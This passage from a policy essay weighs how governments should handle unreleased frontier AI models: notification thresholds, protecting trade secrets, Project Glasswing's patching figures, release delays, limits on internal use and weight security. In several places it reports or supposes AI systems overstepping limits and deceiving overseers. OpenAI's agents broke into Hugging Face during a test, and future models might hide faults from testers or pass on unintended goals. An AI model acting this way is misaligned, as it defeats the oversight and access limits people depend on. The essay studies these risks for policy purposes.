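A duty to notify has to define which models it covers, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that lawmakers can easily make the definition too broad or too narrow. The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Computing power is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include what was used to generate training data or in a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

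These problems are serious for a licensing system, where a badly placed threshold can delay a harmless product. They are less serious for notification, where a threshold that is too low only makes some developers file an unnecessary form. Drafters can therefore set the threshold low and raise it later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

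A spending threshold avoids most of the counting, since companies already keep accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that a spending threshold spares startups. But it could miss a small company that discovered a much cheaper way to train models, so there is good reason to keep a computing threshold as well, as the bill does for incident reports.

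Developers might also split their work to stay under a threshold. A company could train a model in several stages, each below 10^26 operations, or divide the spending among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act addresses both by adding the computing power for later training to that of the original model, and by counting a company's affiliates when measuring revenue and spending. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which on a literal reading leaves out a subsidiary that the company owns directly. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a few extra words would fix it.

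Distillation is harder to deal with because a small model can inherit dangerous skills from a large one while using far less computing power. A company-wide duty handles this better, since a company that has to report on every model its staff use for important work can't avoid reporting one by making it small.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Officials mainly need to know that an unreleased model exists, when staff started using it, what dangerous things it can do and who can use it. A useful notice does not need to explain how the developer made the model. Developers have good reason to worry about giving their secrets to the government, because a competitor could learn a great deal from a description of a new training method, or even from the news that a particular approach works.

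Most of the proposals would also give officials more information than the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could remove trade secrets from the reports it publishes, but it would have to describe the kind of information removed and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make only combined figures public.

Leaks from government files are the more serious worry, because a thief who got into them could learn which companies were worth stealing from. The 2023 order would have made the files an especially attractive target. It required companies to describe the physical and digital protection of their weights and to give the location of their largest clusters, which together would help a thief plan a theft.

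The FRONTIER Act would limit access to the internal-use summaries and incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. But its express exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers only material from the verification organisations, so the Commerce Department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold the quarterly summaries. Every state attorney general who asked for the reports would also hold copies, so dozens of offices would need to protect them.

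Keeping the most sensitive details out of the files would help. An inspector could examine a company's security on site and report only whether it was adequate. Similarly, the bill would already let developers require their yearly compliance auditors to review documents on site and take nothing away. Embedded evaluators could check notices in the same way.

### Reading the reports

The quarterly summaries should be few enough that the Under Secretary would not miss an important one. If ten companies each sent four a year, the Under Secretary would receive 40, and the bill would require a review of every one.

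Incident reports could be much more numerous, because a company wary of a daily fine might report every unintended shortcut in training as a loss of control. A narrow definition of loss of control would keep the numbers down but could exclude the kind of early warning that OpenAI's staff saw in May. It would be better to accept many short reports and sort them quickly. For example, officials could first read those in which a model reached another organisation's systems or hid its actions from its developer.

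Sorting the reports takes people who understand them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the government has too few technical experts in this area. Even a well-drafted notification law would therefore work badly without money for staff.

The choice of agency also matters. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements. The commission has experience punishing companies that mislead the public, but it is not a national security agency. If it received notices about internal models, it would need a quick way to pass those about hacking or biological weapons to national security agencies.

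### Developers abroad

The United States cannot enforce a duty to notify against a laboratory in China for a model that it trains and uses there. The 2023 order was meant to cover some foreign developers indirectly. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Even if those rules had taken full effect, a foreign laboratory could have avoided them by using computers that no American company controlled.

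The FRONTIER Act covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it might apply to a Chinese developer with American customers. But the US government would struggle to check that developer's reports or collect fines from it, and a foreign state's secret laboratory would not register.

Despite this limit, notices from American developers can help defend against foreign ones. After their discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they finish before a hostile laboratory finds the same weaknesses, that laboratory will have much less to attack in their systems, even if the US government never learns of the laboratory's model.

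## Should policy delay releases, restrict internal use, or act without waiting for either?

The best first steps are measures that work regardless of what anyone knows about hidden models, such as guarding weights, repairing widely used software and replacing weak cryptography. Delaying a release can also help if defenders get the model first and have time to make repairs, but in 2026 they repaired flaws much more slowly than models found them. Restrictions on internal use address dangers that a delay does not, but they are the hardest rules to write and probably the easiest to abuse.

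### The adaptation buffer

A developer with a model that nobody else has can give access to the people who maintain important software, so that they can find flaws, fix them and send out updates. Attackers will then have fewer flaws to exploit when a comparable model becomes public. Delaney and Acharya, writing in AI Frontiers, call the period before then an "adaptation buffer". They think developers could arrange the access themselves, though governments might encourage it.

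Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term for a longer period, which ends only when a capability is widely available from any source. She argues that although the best model gets more expensive to train each year, the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A capability that first needs a world-class data centre may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people. Toner would accept modest delays, but mainly wants society to use the time to prepare. Her examples for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, neither of which requires access to an advanced model.

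A developer controls its own release date but not its rivals', so delaying a release protects people only until someone else releases a similar model.

Anthropic chose to delay Mythos Preview, but another developer might not have. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* therefore proposes a legal power to pause a release when a model's capabilities exceed thresholds set in advance. Regulators would not interfere with training, testing or refining, which would protect research but also leave the developer free to use the model internally during the pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants independent checks before release and a "safety case" in which the developer presents evidence that the release is safe. The group concedes that these measures cannot stop capabilities from spreading through published research or unauthorised distillation.

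### What the Mythos partners achieved

The main test of the adaptation buffer is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview. The programme began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, states that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

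In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details. Mozilla's comparison is some evidence that Mythos was better, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Results were much weaker for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in this software. The count on 2 November was as follows.

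| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise, but a patch protects only the users who install it.

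*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives an even lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, VulnCheck's figure is lower because it counts only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. KIberblick also points out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The programme has therefore probably achieved more than the public numbers show.

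Too few people are available to check and repair flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a more careful pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

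A better model adds little if nobody has time to act on what it finds, and who owns the code also affects how quickly flaws are patched. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on public sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code.

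The delay was also shorter than Anthropic expected. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Ten weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong skills of the same kind. On 8 September, when anyone could download that model, Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 flaws as fixed. Even if the true number was three times as high, most of the open-source flaws that Claude had found were probably still unfixed.

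Few defenders could use the delay. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House refused one proposal to give more companies access. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June but estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer when they have to wait for the best tools.

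*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a partial solution that Anthropic found in August. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot give the model their own instructions. A developer can use this method to end the delay for many defenders while keeping it in place for attackers.

### The case against delay

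The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its argument concerns models that can do much of a developer's research, since such a model helps build its successor and could pass on goals that nobody intended or that serve only the few people in charge. The successor might do no damage before its release, but a review at that point would come too late, because the model might already be able to hide its faults from testers, and commercial and international competition would create strong pressure to release it.

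On this view, delaying release does nothing about the most dangerous step. It also lets the developer keep a powerful tool to itself for longer, gives the public and most officials less time to understand what is coming, and prevents outside safety researchers from studying the strongest models. Giving access to selected partners provides few of the benefits of public release, according to the essay.

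At the pace of progress METR measures, each extra month of delay adds about a fifth to an internal model's lead, measured by the length of task it can do. A standing one-month review would keep the public a month further behind than it otherwise would be, but the increase would not accumulate with each new model.

The essay concedes that delaying releases is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term, but calls the effect over roughly one to five years unclear. It considers always releasing models late so that defenders keep the largest possible advantage, but says this would have significant downsides and take unusual discipline. It also says that helping rivals' research is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models publicly.

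METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic supports the essay's premise that internal use matters a great deal. There is much less evidence that models pass hidden goals to their successors. The essay is least convincing on Mythos Preview, which its author would tentatively have released soon after training because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic was trying to prevent attacks on banks, power companies and hospitals, which can do enormous damage without being global catastrophes.

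### Restricting internal use

If the decisive step happens inside the company, a rule could require developers to test and secure a model before staff rely on it. Internal models may lack the safeguards of public ones and have access to the systems that train later models. Keeping a flawed model away from those systems is easier than finding out afterwards what it changed. The check can be short, as Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use took 24 hours.

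*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, proposes that developers keep an inventory of every model their staff use and automatically sort them by risk. Only some would need full testing. The inventory would include variants that no release review covers, such as models without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to be as dangerous as possible.

A crude restriction on internal use could hurt safety research. Researchers build "model organisms", models trained to deceive or cheat, to learn how to detect such behaviour. A law that barred staff from using any model that failed a safety test would also bar these models, which are built to fail. A better rule would let researchers run them but restrict what the models could access.

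Testing is also hard to separate from use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only once staff relied on the model would not have prevented the breach. Testing can also require real access, because a company can't find out whether a model will misuse passwords without letting it find some, even if they are fake. The rule could instead apply to permissions at every stage, unlike the August framework's reported limit on staff access. A developer would have to complete a check before giving a model internet access, control over training code or permission to run unsupervised, whether or not it called the work a test.

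The delay to a developer's research depends on how much the newest model helps. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research and a rule keeps the newest model out of that work for 30 days. Even if staff had no AI during that time, they would lose only the progress they make in 15 days with AI. In practice they would still have the previous model, so the loss would be smaller.

These losses could add up if a rival had no such rule. A developer that lost the full 15 days with every model, and produced a new one every twelve weeks, would lose a three-month lead after six models, or almost a year and a half. A one-day check would hardly change the lead. The estimate also assumes that the rival keeps its own pace, but a rival that learns partly by copying American models would slow down too.

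### The licensing objection

Critics of government review fear that even a voluntary process will become a licensing requirement. In June, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the most persistent critics, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the "escalation of government intervention" against Anthropic's models (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). That month, Thierer also worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026).

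Events gave some support to critics of June's voluntary order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recalls an earlier warning that the order would amount to compulsory approval. Within a month the government had forced Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, points to China, where a light registration requirement became a licensing system once regulators began withholding approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also calls the American framework voluntary in name only, so the complaint does not come only from opponents of regulation.

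They were all writing about releases, but the objection is at least as strong for internal use. An official who could keep a company's best model from its own researchers would have power over everything the company makes next. The company might make concessions on unrelated matters to get the model back, and the public couldn't notice if the model were secret.

Lawmakers could reduce this danger and still keep checks by publishing the tests, letting independent evaluators run them, and allowing internal use automatically if nobody objects within a few days. An official who wanted to block a model for longer would have to give reasons to a court. These rules would be far milder than the bill that Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). That bill would pause AI development indefinitely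 and set prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. But the milder rules would work only if a government that keeps its own framework secret became much more open.

### Measures that need no knowledge of hidden models

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers appear. It recommends also reducing the harm a given capability can do once it has spread. A government can start on this without knowing which laboratory has the capability or when it will release a model.

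Protecting weights comes first because their theft is so hard to reverse. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for AI developers. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, and level 5 might stop most high-priority operations by the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. It also reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began. Partner programmes create this risk because everyone given early access is another way for intruders to get in.

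The essay proposes that companies start by strengthening protection for internal models that pose more risk than their best public model. This would cost less than raising security everywhere, and companies could learn what works before extending it. The government would not need a list of these models, but each company would need a good list of its own.

Developers have reasons to spend too little on security. AI Frontiers notes that isolated networks slow research and put off staff who like an open workplace, and that a company gets only part of the benefit when it secures software its competitors also use. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, proposes that agencies share intelligence about foreign hackers with developers and that one agency take the lead.

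Repairing software also doesn't require knowing about a particular model. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* mentions that the June order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to help find and patch flaws. Anthropic recommends faster updates, logins that require more than a password, and good records of network activity. The last two help even against flaws nobody has found yet. The same reasoning supports replacing the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses.

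The three approaches differ in which harms they reduce.

| Harm | Delaying release | Restricting internal use | Security and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse a public model | Postpones it | Little effect | Reduce the damage |
| A thief copies an internal model | No effect | Helps if security comes before use | Make theft harder |
| A model breaks out during a test | No effect | Helps if the rule covers testing | Limit how far it gets |
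| A foreign state attacks with a hidden model | No effect, unless defenders use the time for repairs | No effect | Reduce the damage |
| A developer's leaders misuse their own model | May prolong their advantage | Helps if outsiders enforce it | Little effect outside hacking |
| AI research outruns oversight | May make it worse | Slows it | Little effect |

Security and software repairs protect least against the people who already control a model. Securing the weights does not stop a chief executive who has authorised access. Repaired software would make it harder for a company to hack its competitors, but the company could still use the model to dominate a market or influence an election. Preventing that requires outside scrutiny or limits on internal use.

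Some of this spending would be worthwhile even if no dangerous hidden model existed. Ordinary criminals also exploit old software flaws, and vaccines developed against engineered diseases may work against natural ones. High-level security for weights is harder to justify that way, although it also protects trade secrets. Repairs can be wasteful too. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would spend a lot of time on minor problems. Governments can limit the waste by paying first for repairs to internet-facing software that hospitals, banks or utilities depend on.

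### The evidence behind the disagreement

People who expect most harm to come from outside users tend to favour delay, and those who worry about internal use want controls there. There are examples of both dangers. The Cipher Brief mentions Anthropic's announcement that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach came from a research model that no customer could use. Neither case shows which danger will be larger in future, and that probably depends on which skill the model has. Help with biological weapons is most worrying when millions of people can ask for it, so delay makes most sense there. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that attackers have more of an advantage in biology than in hacking, but also that refusals can block dangerous requests in biology without hurting defenders much. Skill at AI research has its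 effects mainly through the developer's own use, and delaying the release of a model with that skill may do more harm than good.

Supporters and opponents of delay also disagree about whether defenders use the extra time. Project Glasswing suggests that large companies do, at least for their own products, and that volunteers mostly cannot. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that repairs came in time, or that attackers had little interest in those flaws. The finding is not evidence about the thousands of unpublished flaws. A better measure would be how many important systems had installed the patches before GLM-5.3 came out, but nobody seems to have published that.

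How long a delay is useful depends on how close rivals are. According to Lawfare, opponents of the voluntary review feared that it could slow American developers and hand China the lead. The best released Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, which leaves time for a check lasting days or a delay lasting weeks. A year's delay would mostly inconvenience the developer's own customers, because attackers could use someone else's model long before it ended. There is similar evidence in Anthropic's ledger, which marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws if repairs wait too long. Anyone planning a delay should therefore decide beforehand which repairs it is for and who will make them.
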